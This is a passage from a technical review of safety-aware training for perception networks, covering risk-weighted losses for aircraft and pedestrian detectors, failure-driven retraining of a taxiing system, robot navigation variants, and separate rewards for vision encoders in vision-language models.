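The direction of an error can matter. Suppose the pendulum is at rest at 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees from upright. Gravity accelerates it downward at 3.0 radians per second squared. By the published formulas, a controller given the correct angle pushes back at 3.3, just enough to overcome gravity. If the network estimates 0.4 radians, the controller pushes at the motor's limit of 6.0 and the pendulum rises faster. If the network estimates 0, the controller does nothing and the pendulum falls. Both estimates are wrong by 0.2 radians, so the squared-error loss penalizes them equally,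 but the risk term penalizes the second far more.

The motor's limit also makes some states unrecoverable. If the pendulum is at rest at 30 degrees, gravity accelerates it at 7.5, which is more than the motor can counter, so it falls even with perfect perception.

The table shows the average number of time steps before failure, with a maximum of 500. Each figure comes from five trained networks, with 100 runs per network. Corso and colleagues tried five values of α and reported the best results in the main text.

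| Use of the risk | Training images | Ordinary training | Best α | Range over five values of α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra term in the loss | 10,000 | 234 | 492 | 391–492 |
| Choice of images | 50 | 152 | 500 | 273–500 |

Every value of α beat ordinary training, though the size of the improvement depended on the value. The average over the five values was 466 steps for the loss and 390 for the choice of images. The results of ordinary training also varied a lot between networks, with standard errors of 62 and 89 steps. The weakest result for chosen images, 273 steps, is only about one standard error better than ordinary training.

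Performance seemed to fall when α was too high. Corso and colleagues think this is because always assuming the worst may make failure look inevitable everywhere. Accurate estimates then wouldn't lower the computed risk, so training wouldn't reward the network for producing them.

### The aircraft test

The aircraft experiment used YOLOv5s, a network with 7.2 million parameters, trained on 10,000 images from the X-Plane flight simulator. It compared four methods, with three networks trained for each: ordinary training, the risk loss, images chosen by risk, and the risk loss combined with images chosen by risk.

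The researchers then tested each detector in 1,000 simulated closed-loop encounters. The two aircraft approached each other roughly head-on in straight lines. Without an avoidance manoeuvre, every encounter would have ended in a near mid-air collision, defined as the aircraft coming within 50 metres vertically and 100 metres horizontally at the same time. The researchers also measured precision and recall on 1,000 separate images.

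| Training | Near mid-air collisions | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Risk in the loss | slightly fewer | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| Risk-chosen images | 33% fewer | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Both | 37% fewer | 0.79 | 0.39 |

Near mid-air collisions fell by a third or more, but recall hardly changed on the test images, where aircraft were spread evenly across the field of view. The detectors apparently found more of the aircraft that mattered for safety in the encounters. This is stronger evidence for treating accuracy and safety separately than a comparison of different detectors would be, because the network design, number of images and controller were the same. However, with only three networks per method, the difference between the 33 and 37 percent reductions is too small to show that the risk loss added any benefit.

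The risk loss may have helped the pendulum more than the aircraft detector because it distinguished overestimates from underestimates, which squared error does not. An aircraft detector can reduce the risk of a miss only by being more confident, and the ordinary loss already rewards that.

The form of the risk term may have further weakened its effect. If p comes from a score through the logistic function, cross-entropy pushes the score up in proportion to 1 − p, while the risk term pushes it up in proportion to p(1 − p), multiplied by λ and the state's weight. At p = 0.01, 1 − p is 0.99 and p(1 − p) is 0.0099. The extra push is therefore very weak for aircraft that the detector confidently misses, where it is most needed.

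### What the chosen images changed

Sampling images in proportion to w has the same average effect as sampling them uniformly and multiplying each image's loss by w. The more successful half of the method is therefore a danger-weighted classification loss, with calculated weights instead of the hand-made ones other researchers have tried on recorded driving. Sampling gives the network more distinct examples of dangerous situations, whereas a larger weight would only make the network learn more from the few it has. Sampling also works with any training program, since it doesn't require differentiating the risk.

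But the two sets of images differed in more than risk. For ordinary training, the researchers placed the other aircraft anywhere in the field of view, with random orientations. For the risk-chosen images, they drew speeds of 45 to 55 metres per second and relative headings of 120 to 240 degrees, the same ranges as in the test encounters. The risk-chosen images therefore showed mostly oncoming aircraft, as the test did, and some of the 33 percent may come from this resemblance. A fairer baseline would use the same speeds and headings but choose altitude differences and times without regard to risk.

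*Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2023) later used simulations to find which combinations of detector properties, such as detection probability and field of view, keep the chance of failure below a limit. A designer can then aim for those properties with any training method. *AVOIDDS* (2023) added a public set of aircraft images, detectors trained on them, and a simulator for testing detectors in closed loop. These would make the missing comparison easier to run.

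Drone researchers have used similar calculations more recently. *Anticipatory Risk-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe Flight Through Dynamic Clutter* (2026) describes a visual encoder that learns from a map of future collision risk, which the simulator calculates from how soon and how closely each obstacle will pass. In *OmniRisk* (2026), a program chooses when and how closely an obstacle should pass, then calculates its starting position from these values, so that most training examples are near-collisions. The network goes beyond detection by learning to predict the risk of possible flight paths.

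### False alarms and missing memory

The risk term covers only missed aircraft, because Corso and colleagues assume that false alarms make flying less efficient but do not affect the risk of collision. A detector could therefore become safer by their measure just by reporting aircraft more often. They checked for this in the appendix, and the precision figures show no general drop.

Every image in this check contained another aircraft, so it can't measure how often the detector raises an alarm in an empty sky, where most aircraft spend nearly all their time. The encounters can't measure this either, since each one required a manoeuvre. Nuisance alerts matter because they distract pilots and make them trust the system less, as Katz and colleagues explain in their 2025 review. TCAS, the collision avoidance system that large airliners must carry, has been prone to such alerts in busy airspace.

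The experiment also makes the task after a detection easier than it might be. Once the camera detects an aircraft, the system gets its altitude and other details by querying it. A glider without a transponder could not reply to the query, so the system would have to estimate those details from the camera images too, which would add errors.

Corso and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee safety, so any detector trained with it still needs separate validation. They also note that it assumes a perception system without memory, whereas many real systems combine several images before reporting an object.

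The risk calculation also treats successive misses as independent. If a detector misses 62 percent of aircraft, the calculation puts the chance of ten misses in a row at 0.8 percent. The true chance could be much higher if the same patch of ground clutter hides the aircraft in every image. *Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis* (Katz, 2023) lists dependence on past observations as future work.

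### Retraining on failures found by search

Engineers can run the complete system in a simulator, search for failures, and add images of them to the training data, instead of calculating risk in advance.

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu et al., 2020) did this with TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system. A camera on the right wing films the runway. A network estimates the plane's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and a hand-written controller steers. The researchers used VerifAI, a toolkit that varies simulation conditions and records which runs break a given requirement. They varied the plane's starting position and angle, the clouds, the rain and the time of day.

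Each run lasted 30 seconds and began with the plane up to 8 metres from the centreline. The plane had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of the run. It did so in 55.2 percent of about 4,000 runs, and it left the runway in 9.1 percent.

They then looked for causes. The system did badly in the early morning and at an intersection with another runway, where the markings were hard to see. It also behaved erratically on sunny afternoons. The researchers suspected the plane's own shadow, and when they switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic behaviour disappeared.

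To find out which component was at fault, they replaced the network's estimates with the true values and repeated the failed runs. Every run then met the requirement, so the errors came from perception, not the controller. This simple test solves part of the credit assignment problem and can be used whenever a simulator can supply the true state.

Next, they trained new networks from scratch with the ordinary loss and the same number of images as the original.

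| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New, drawn at random from the test conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| New, spread evenly over the test conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| New, with extra images from the difficult parts of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from images that covered the test conditions better but weren't chosen to target failures. Extra images from the difficult parts raised the success rate by another three points. Over about 4,000 runs, that gain is larger than chance variation between runs would explain, but it could still reflect luck in training because there was only one network of each kind. The last two rates of leaving the runway, 0.6 and 0.5 percent, are not really different, since they correspond to about 24 and 20 runs. The network with extra images did better at the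 intersection and worse than the other two new networks on the rest of the runway.

Adding failures to an existing dataset worked less well. The researchers took the network with 82 percent success and trained it further on its old images plus 20 percent new ones. More images of general conditions raised success to 85 percent. Images from conditions where the search had found failures left it at 82 percent, and images from the intersection alone lowered it to 73 percent.

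A failure is therefore not always a useful training example. At the intersection, the markings that the network relies on are partly missing, so the image may contain too little information to learn from, and training on many such images may worsen the network's performance elsewhere. The weighting of Corso and colleagues would not prevent this, because it measures how harmful an error is in each state, not whether the network could learn to avoid it.

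Fremont and colleagues stress that failing in 14 percent of runs is far too often for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet is only a prototype.

### Mapping every unsafe starting point

Random runs can miss rare failures. In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) calculated which starting states lead a plane using TaxiNet off the runway. They divided the plane's sideways position, its position along the runway and its heading into 101 values each, which gives about a million combinations. For each combination, they rendered the camera image and recorded the steering command. They then used a calculation similar to dynamic programming to work backwards from the runway's edge and find all the states from which the plane would eventually cross it.

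They repeated this with perfect perception in place of the network. Some states near the edge were still unsafe because the plane could not turn in time. The network was responsible for the other unsafe states. This comparison separates unavoidable failures from avoidable ones, much as Corso and colleagues do by subtracting the risk that remains when perception makes no error.

In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) extended the calculation to five runways and to different times of day and cloud conditions, using a neural network to approximate the unsafe set. The calculation took about 15 hours. They estimate that simulating a million runs one by one would have taken about 70 days.

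Their maps show that large estimation errors and system failures often occur in different places. From some states, the plane recovered even though the network's estimate was far off, while from others a small error grew until the plane left the runway. Darkness helped in some cases. In the morning, the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline, but at night the marking was too dim to cause this error.

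The researchers then retrained the network on the original training data plus images from the unsafe set, labelled with the true positions. The unsafe set shrank by 20 percent. The average estimation error over 125 runs fell by 10 percent on a runway that supplied none of the new images. The researchers had to repeat the new images to give them enough influence, while keeping enough ordinary images to limit forgetting. The retrained network still did worse than the original from some starting states.

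### Leaving the network unchanged

Chakraborty and colleagues also tried leaving the perception network unchanged and training a second network to recognise images from the unsafe set. The plane slowed by 0.01 metres per second whenever this second network flagged an image. This reduced the unsafe set from 25.75 to 14.83 percent of all states, a 42 percent reduction, compared with 20 percent for retraining.

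The advantage may be smaller than it looks. The map covers only the next ten seconds. The system handles 25 images per second, so ten seconds of continuous warnings would slow the plane from 5 to 2.5 metres per second without stopping it. Some of the runway departures counted as prevented may therefore only have been delayed. Slowing the plane was also not an option in retraining, and the researchers did not test the two together.

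*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses risk while the vehicle is moving, in a simulation where one car follows another. A network learns from past data which true states could lie behind each perception output. If any of them is dangerous, the controller acts as if the riskiest one were true. This correction kept the car safe in 33 of 45 scenarios in which the original system had broken a safety requirement. The corrected runs took only 2.8 percent longer on average, so the car did not stay safe by braking all the time. In the other 12 scenarios, the network's learned range of possible states did not always include the true one.

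Researchers now also retrain complete driving models on their failures. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests AutoVLA, which produces driving actions from camera images and text, in simulated scenes where a vehicle hides a pedestrian. The original model hit the pedestrian in 35.6 percent of closed-loop tests. Two rounds of further closed-loop training lowered this to 12.3 percent, while further open-loop training raised it to 74.9 percent.

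## Recorded driving data: losses weighted by danger

The easiest way to bring safety into a detector's training is to keep the labelled recordings and the classification loss, but give more weight to errors on dangerous objects. This requires no simulator or reward. In their work on aircraft, Corso and colleagues calculated these weights from a specific controller. Researchers who work with recorded drives usually base them on the geometry of the scene, such as how far away a pedestrian is and how soon the car could hit them.

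### A worst-case time to collision

*A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues, 2024) gives each pedestrian in nuScenes a criticality score between 0 and 1, based mainly on time to collision. Time to collision is usually calculated by assuming that the car and the pedestrian keep their current speed and direction, so it predicts no collision between a passing car and someone standing at the kerb, even if they are about to step out.

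Lyssenko and colleagues therefore used reachable sets. A reachable set contains every position that a person or vehicle could occupy after a given time, however unlikely. The pedestrian's set depends on how fast they can accelerate. The car's set assumes that it keeps its speed and stays in the lanes of its route. The worst-case time to collision is the first moment τ at which the two sets overlap:

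TTC = min { τ : R_car(τ) ∩ R_ped(τ) ≠ ∅ }

Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second and a pedestrian is standing 20 metres ahead, 2 metres to the side of the lane. If the pedestrian can accelerate at 2 m/s² in any direction (a figure chosen for illustration), they could be 1 metre from where they started after one second and 4 metres after two. The sets of positions that the car and pedestrian could reach first overlap after about 1.8 seconds.

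This measure has a blind spot. A slow car has a small reachable set, so even a pedestrian right next to it can have a long time to collision. The score therefore includes the distance d as well:

κ_c = 1 − (TTC / TTC_max)²

κ_d = 1 − (d / d_max)²

κ = (2κ_c + κ_d) / 3

Each part falls to zero at its limit, TTC_max or d_max. With limits of 4 seconds and 40 metres (also for illustration), the pedestrian at the kerb has a criticality of (2 × 0.80 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.78.

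### How the score enters the loss

Lyssenko and colleagues start from focal loss with γ = 2. For pedestrians, they change the exponent in its factor (1 − p)^γ to 2 − κ. The loss stays the same for other classes and for pedestrians with κ = 0. For a pedestrian with κ = 1, the exponent falls to 1, which raises the loss.

But the increase is uneven. The table compares the new loss with ordinary focal loss for a pedestrian with κ = 1. The last column compares their derivatives with respect to the network's score, which determine how strongly training raises the score.

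| Probability given to the pedestrian | Loss, relative to focal loss | Push on the score, relative to focal loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 0.92 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times | 6.7 times |

Most of the extra weight goes to pedestrians the detector already finds with confidence. If the detector gives a critical pedestrian a probability of only 0.1, the gradient is slightly smaller than it would be without the extra weight. Multiplying the whole loss by 1 + κ would avoid this, because with κ = 1 it would double the gradient at every probability.

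### Results for critical and other pedestrians

Lyssenko and colleagues tested the loss on two detectors, RetinaNet and FCOS, using images from the front camera. They counted a pedestrian as critical if the worst-case time to collision was under 1.7 seconds and the distance was under 20 metres. Only 159 pedestrians in the validation data, about 2 percent, met both conditions. Another 1,126 were within 20 metres but had a longer time to collision, and they counted as potentially critical. More than 6,300 were farther away.

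The first three columns of figures show recall, and all figures are percentages.

| Detector and loss | Critical | Potentially critical | Not critical | Precision, all pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet, focal loss (γ = 2) | 88.1 | 79.0 | 44.1 | 78.2 |
| RetinaNet, focal loss (γ = 1) | 89.9 | 77.5 | 41.1 | 83.0 |
| RetinaNet, safety-adapted loss | 90.6 | 80.3 | 43.3 | 77.8 |
| FCOS, focal loss (γ = 2) | 91.8 | 87.9 | 64.9 | 31.6 |
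| FCOS, focal loss (γ = 1) | 83.0 | 79.6 | 53.5 | 32.0 |
| FCOS, safety-adapted loss | 95.0 | 87.8 | 64.4 | 32.2 |

After retraining, both detectors found more critical pedestrians and lost less than one percentage point of recall on the non-critical ones. But there were only 159 critical pedestrians, so the gains were four more people for RetinaNet and five for FCOS. Even if RetinaNet had still found every pedestrian it found before, a four-to-zero split would happen by chance one time in eight. There are no repeated training runs to show how much the results vary.

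In the rows with γ = 1, the lower exponent applies to everything, including the background. For RetinaNet, this change alone accounted for about three of the four extra critical pedestrians. For FCOS, it made recall much worse in every group, so the benefit there seemed to depend on choosing which pedestrians get the lower exponent.

The reachable sets may not have been necessary. When Lyssenko and colleagues used distance alone as the score, both detectors found just as many critical pedestrians as with the full score. But precision fell from 77.8 to 72.1 percent for RetinaNet and from 32.2 to 29.1 percent for FCOS, which means more false alarms. The danger of those false alarms is unknown, because calculating criticality requires a true position, which a false detection doesn't have.

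An experiment like this can show which pedestrians a detector finds more often and what performance it loses elsewhere, but not whether there would be fewer collisions, because no planner or controller acts on the detections. Recall also doesn't measure whether the misses come in a row. FCOS had about two false detections for every correct one with either loss, and a car that braked for every false one would be hard to use.

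### Boxes that err toward the car

Safety depends on where a detector places an object as well as whether it detects it. Ordinary IoU penalizes a box equally for being a metre too far away or a metre too close, but placing a truck too far away may make the car brake too late, while placing it too close only makes the car brake early.

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *EC-IoU*, gave more weight to the parts of an object that are nearer to the car. A point at distance ρ from the car has the weight

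w = (ρ_centre / ρ)^α

where ρ_centre is the distance to the object's centre and α sets how strongly nearness counts. The measure then replaces the overlap and the object's area in the IoU formula with weighted versions.

If a vehicle is 4 metres long and its centre is 10 metres ahead, a predicted box of the right size has an IoU of 0.6 whether it is 1 metre too close or 1 metre too far. With α = 4, and ignoring the vehicle's width, the EC-IoU is 0.72 for the closer box and 0.47 for the farther one. Training with 1 − EC-IoU as the loss therefore favours boxes that are too close over boxes that are too far by the same distance.

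The centre of every object has a weight of 1, so this loss does not prioritise one object over another, such as a pedestrian in the lane over one on the pavement at the same distance. The loss concerns where the box is placed, and Liao and colleagues suggest combining it with weights for whole objects.

In 2024, Liao and colleagues fine-tuned a camera detector with EC-IoU loss on KITTI, an older driving dataset, and reported the best of ten runs. Average precision for cars, using EC-IoU to match boxes, rose from 14.5 to 18.5 percent. Fine-tuning with ordinary IoU loss reached 18.0 percent, so the weighting toward the car carrying the camera added half a point. For pedestrians, the same measure fell from 5.6 to 5.3 percent. They suspect that the dataset has too few pedestrians, especially close ones.

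In a 2026 study, Liao and colleagues applied the loss to SparseDrive, a network that learns detection and planning together. They trained each version ten times on nuScenes and checked whether the planned paths hit any recorded objects.

| Detection loss | Nuscenes detection score (%) | Plans that collide (%) | Distance from the human's path (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.43 | 0.111 | 0.59 |
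| With EC-IoU, α = 2 | 51.68 | 0.086 | 0.60 |
| With EC-IoU, α = 4 | 51.46 | 0.078 | 0.60 |

The share of plans that collided fell by 30 percent while the detection score got slightly worse, as one would expect if training improved safety at some loss of general accuracy. But the validation data has only about 6,000 frames (150 drives of 20 seconds, labeled twice a second), so the drop is from roughly seven colliding plans per run to five. Averaging over ten runs reduces the noise, but the spread between runs is not reported.

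The original SparseDrive loss also had no overlap term. The KITTI results suggest that adding ordinary IoU might have helped just as much, and a version with α = 0 would have tested this. The test was open loop, so the car never carried out its own plans. Liao and colleagues list closed-loop simulation as a next step for their work on perception shared between cars and roadside sensors.

### Who decides which errors are dangerous

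Every weight described so far depends on choices made before training, without using the planner. Lyssenko and colleagues chose the motion models, the two limits and the double weight on time to collision, while Liao and colleagues chose to use distance.

No standard guides these choices. *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories*, a 2023 study of which objects a car must perceive, found no clear consensus on which measure or threshold to use. In *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026) showed how widely the common measures differ. The team labelled 5.5 million objects from simulated traffic that included accidents, then checked which pedestrians each measure would flag.

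Ordinary time to collision flagged only 3 percent of the pedestrians labelled critical. Time to accident, which measures the time between the start of an evasive manoeuvre and the collision, flagged 97 percent, but 91 percent of the pedestrians it flagged were labelled "not critical". A loss weighted by time to collision would therefore ignore nearly all the critical pedestrians, while weighting by time to accident would be close to ordinary training. Gamerdinger and colleagues built the labels partly from some of the same measures, so the labels aren't definitive either.

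Reachable sets have a similar problem, because their size depends on the assumed limits on acceleration. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* assumes ordinary driving, with braking of at most 3 m/s². If it used the physical limit of about 10 m/s², nearly every object would count as a collision risk.

Recordings also bias the weights, because the human driver has often already reacted to the danger. Suppose a pedestrian is in the lane 12.5 m ahead and can accelerate at 2 m/s². If the car is moving at 10 m/s, the worst-case time to collision is 1.1 seconds, so the pedestrian is critical under the 1.7-second limit. If the driver has already slowed to 5 m/s, the time is 1.8 seconds and the pedestrian is no longer critical. A car whose detector had missed the pedestrian would still be going fast, so the weight is too low for the situation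 the training is meant to prevent.

Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024), in *Object criticality for safer navigation*, point out that there is little evidence that such scores make driving safer. Their own criticality score combines an object's distance, the time to collision and whether its path is likely to cross the vehicle's. They use it to calculate safety-weighted recall, the share of the total criticality that a detector finds. If the pedestrian in the lane scores 0.9 and the parked car across the road 0.1, a detector that finds only the pedestrian gets 0.9 and one that finds only the car gets 0.1. Ordinary recall is 0.5 for both.

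They then used PKL on ten recorded drives to test whether the scores could help a planner without retraining. Dropping detections with low criticality improved one detector's average PKL from 79.0 to 43.8 and hardly changed the other's (4.10 to 4.08). However, they picked the best threshold on the same ten drives, and a threshold of zero would have left PKL unchanged, so this procedure could not have made average PKL worse. Keeping every highly critical detection, however low its confidence, worsened the first detector's PKL to 81.4 because many of those objects did not exist, although in one scene it recovered a real bus that the confidence threshold had removed.

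### Weights for forecasting, with and without the controller

Researchers have also used danger-weighted losses to train networks that predict where other road users will go. In *STRAP*, Ning, Bian and colleagues (2025) multiplied the loss by a factor that grows with closeness and predicted collision risk. They trained the same network with and without this factor on recorded highway traffic. With it, the average error fell only about 2 percent, from 3.61 to 3.53 metres, in the situations closest to a collision, and stayed at 1.87 metres in those without a predicted collision.

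*Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) multiplies the loss whenever a predicted coordinate is off by more than a set distance. This weight depends on the size of the error and not on the danger, so the loss is also multiplied for a large error on a pedestrian walking away from the road.

McAllister and colleagues took the weights from the controller instead of choosing a danger measure. Their best version samples ten predictions for each pedestrian and uses the largest resulting change in the car's command as the weight. This works on recorded data, and they needed the CARLA simulator only to record the drives and test the result. Their 2022 experiments compared several versions, with 100 test runs each.

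| Training loss | Collisions | Average prediction error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 11 | 2.09 |
| Weighted by average change in the command | 7 | 2.29 |
| Weighted by largest change in the command | 1 | 2.14 |
| Weighted by the command's derivative at the predicted path | 4 | 1.98 |
| Change in the command only, no label loss | 14 | 3.48 |

Chance could explain the differences among the three weighted versions. The last row suggests that the controller's response works better as a weight on the label loss than as a replacement for it. McAllister and colleagues also tried a version that never runs the controller. They trained a network to imitate the car's recorded driving and used its attention to each pedestrian as the weight. Collisions fell only from 11 to 9.

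Pedestrians crossed the road more often in the tests than in training. This may have favoured the weighted versions, since a network trained with equal weights learns mostly from people who stay on the pavement. Simply giving more weight to pedestrians who cross might have worked too, but the experiment did not test this.

The same idea could supply weights for a detector. A program would delete one labelled object at a time from a recorded scene and rerun the controller. In the example with the pedestrian in the lane, deleting the pedestrian changes the command from braking at 4 m/s² to accelerating at 3 m/s², a difference of 7 m/s², while deleting the parked car does not change the command. Neither Lyssenko and colleagues nor Liao and colleagues tried such weights. The weights would still reflect the human driver's speed and, like PKL, would measure changes in behaviour rather than harm.

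## Controlled comparisons: whether the reward should reach the perception network

A perception network trained with a danger-weighted loss still learns only from labels. When engineers train perception and control together, the reward for good driving can change the perception weights too. Engineers can allow this, block it, or freeze the perception network. Very few studies compare these options with everything else held equal.

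Suppose a perception network with weights φ turns a sensor reading into an estimate ŝ, and a policy network then samples a command u with probability π(u | ŝ). Both are neural networks, so derivatives can pass from the command back through the estimate to φ. The policy gradient then pushes the perception weights in the direction

A × ∂ln π(u | ŝ)/∂ŝ × ∂ŝ/∂φ

A is the advantage, the return that followed the command minus the return expected at that point. Only the command is random here, whereas Fan and colleagues sampled their detector's boxes. The estimate shifts in whatever direction makes well-rewarded commands more likely, even if it becomes less accurate.

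### One robot trained in three ways

The most direct comparison comes from JESSI, a system that steers small wheeled robots among pedestrians. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* introduced the system in October 2026.

JESSI's perception network takes the last five laser scans, with 100 beams each, and outputs ten candidate people. Each candidate has a confidence score and probability distributions for position and velocity. The policy network receives this list and the robot's state and goal. It also receives features of the latest scan from an early layer of the perception network, so it has some information about objects missing from the list. Finally, a fixed rule restricts the possible commands so that the robot's next position does not overlap any point in the latest scan.

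Training has three stages. The perception network first learns from labels for about 20 hours, and the policy then spends ten minutes learning to imitate an existing planner. Reinforcement learning takes another seven hours, with the loss

L = L_actor + 0.5 L_value − 0.0005 H + 0.05 L_perception

L_actor makes commands with a positive advantage more likely. L_value trains a separate output to predict the return, and H keeps the commands varied enough for the robot to try new ones. L_perception is the label loss from the first stage. It penalizes wrong confidence scores and any distribution that gives the true position or velocity a low probability.

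The researchers trained three variants, which differ only in how this last stage affects the perception weights.

| Variant | Reward changes perception | Labels change perception |
|---|---|---|
| Joint (JESSI-MT) | Yes | Yes |
| Blocked (JESSI-MD) | No | Yes |
| Frozen (JESSI-PO) | No | No |

Comparing joint with blocked training shows how the reward affects perception, while comparing blocked with frozen training shows the effect of training perception further on labeled scans from the robot's own runs. Fan and colleagues' experiment could not separate these two effects. The JESSI study has no variant whose perception learns from the reward alone, so it can't show whether the label loss is necessary.

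The robot receives a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.5 for hitting a person or 0.05 for hitting an obstacle. If it comes within 0.2 metres of a person, it loses (0.2 − d)/8 in each quarter-second step, where d is the distance in metres. Staying 0.1 metres from a person for one second therefore carries the same 0.05 penalty as hitting an obstacle. Two smaller terms reward progress and penalize fast turning.

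### What the three variants did

The researchers tested the robots in simulation with one to ten people and one to five obstacles. The first setup has nine kinds of scene, such as doorways and corridors with oncoming people, and three of the nine did not appear in training. The second setup is an open space where the obstacles are people standing still. A comfortable distance means more than half a metre from everyone.

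| Setup and variant | Success (%) | Hit a person (%) | Hit an obstacle (%) | Ran out of time (%) | Trip time (s) | At a comfortable distance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: joint | 94.2 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 18.25 | 90.1 |
| First: blocked | 94.9 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 17.88 | 88.2 |
| First: frozen | 95.1 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 18.03 | 87.9 |
| Second: joint | 99.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 20.55 | 89.7 |
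| Second: blocked | 99.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 19.82 | 87.5 |
| Second: frozen | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 19.73 | 87.9 |

The differences in success and collisions are too small to favour any variant. The researchers do not report the number of test runs, and they did not repeat the training. If each variant had 1,000 runs in the first setup, the 0.9-point gap in success rate between joint and frozen training would be about one standard error. With that many runs, the robots would have hit a person 0, 3 and 1 times across the three variants. If joint and blocked training were equally safe, all three of their collisions would still fall on the same variant one time in four.

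The difference in distance is more credible because it appears in both setups. With joint training, the robot spent about 10 percent of its trip within half a metre of someone, compared with about 12 percent for the other two variants. On an 18-second trip, that is roughly 0.3 seconds less. The joint variant also moved more smoothly in both setups.

This result may reflect a more cautious policy rather than better perception. The jointly trained robot took slightly longer to reach its goal, and in the first setup it ran out of time more often. An existing planner in the same test kept a comfortable distance 93.5 percent of the time but ran out of time in 18.5 percent of runs. A larger penalty for coming close to people might have had a similar effect on the frozen variant, but the researchers did not test this. They suggest that the reward could teach the perception network to focus on the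 people who matter most for navigation, but they do not report each variant's perception accuracy after training.

Other design choices mattered more than letting the reward reach the perception network, which changed the time spent at a comfortable distance by about two points. The researchers also trained a plain network that maps laser scans directly to commands. Adding JESSI's safe-command method to that network reduced the time at a comfortable distance by 2.6 points in the first setup and 6.6 in the second.

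JESSI's design also limits how many collisions better perception could prevent. After label training, the perception network sometimes failed to recognise people who were standing still. Two older planners that relied entirely on the network's list of people hit stationary people in 20.0 and 36.3 percent of runs in the second setup. The frozen variant of JESSI used the same perception weights but hit nobody, because it also had the scan features and the rule against unsafe commands. The simulated people also avoided the robot during the tests, though not during training. Letting the reward reach the perception network might matter more in a system like that of Fan and colleagues, where the controller receives only a list of objects.

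The trials on real robots can't settle the question because they used only the joint variant. One robot had a 360-degree laser scanner, and the other had a depth camera whose images the researchers converted into scans about 60 degrees wide. They trained the system further in simulation for each sensor and measured an average computing time of 20 milliseconds per decision, but reported no success rates.

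Freezing the perception network is therefore a reasonable default for a robot like this. It needs the least computation, and the case for letting the reward change perception rests on a small gain in comfort.

### When training punishes a correct reading

A reward can mislead a perception network because it also depends on everything that happens after perception. Cho, Park and Park (November 2026), in *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?*, call this problem module-level credit entanglement. Their study uses vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In these models, a vision encoder turns the image into numerical features, a projector converts them into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the reasoning and the answer.

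A common way to train such models is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to each question, 12 in this study, and each answer gets a reward R. The advantage of an answer is

A = (R − average R of the group) / (standard deviation of R in the group)

All three parts of the model learn from the same advantage. If the vision encoder correctly reads a length of 10 from a geometry diagram but the language model then makes an arithmetic mistake, the answer is wrong and training pushes the encoder away from a correct reading. If the model misreads the diagram and still reaches the right answer, training reinforces the misreading. The same problem would arise in a car if the detector found a pedestrian in time but the controller braked too late.

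The shared advantage is still partly informative about perception. Cho and colleagues had another AI model judge whether the model had read the image correctly in each response. With GRPO, the share of a problem's responses with a correct reading had a correlation of 0.43 with the share that received a positive advantage.

Their remedy gives the vision encoder its own reward:

1. A language model writes short questions about facts that are visible in the diagram and necessary for the solution, such as the length marked on one side.
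2. The model in training answers the whole list 12 times.
3. A set of answers gets a positive reward if more than 70 percent are correct and a negative one otherwise. The size of the reward depends on how strong the evidence is. With four questions, four correct answers give +0.66, two give −0.67 and none gives −1.00.
4. The program compares each reward with the others for the same problem. It ignores any set whose comparison has the opposite sign to its reward.
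5. The result updates only the vision encoder. The projector and the language model learn only from whether the final answers are correct.

The labelled facts set the direction of the encoder's update, but the final answers still affect its size for each problem. The update is multiplied by √(u(1 − u)), where u is the share of final answers that are correct, so it is largest when half are correct and zero when all or none are. McAllister and colleagues' best loss for predicting pedestrians' paths combined labels and outcomes in a similar way.

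Cho and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 2,101 geometry problems and tested it on seven benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning.

| What the vision encoder learns from | What the language model learns from | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | No further training | 33.61 |
| Final answers | Final answers | 35.20 |
| Nothing (frozen) | Final answers | 35.87 |
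| Final answers and questions about the image | Final answers | 36.13 |
| Final answers and questions about the image | Final answers and questions about the image | 34.00 |
| Questions about the image | Final answers | 37.21 |

Training the encoder on final answers lowered accuracy by 0.67 points compared with freezing it, and adding final answers to the encoder's own reward lowered it by 1.08 points. The first difference is only about one standard error, given roughly 15,000 test questions and treating the two models' answers as independent. Cho and colleagues do not report repeated training runs, which would show how much accuracy varies by chance from run to run.

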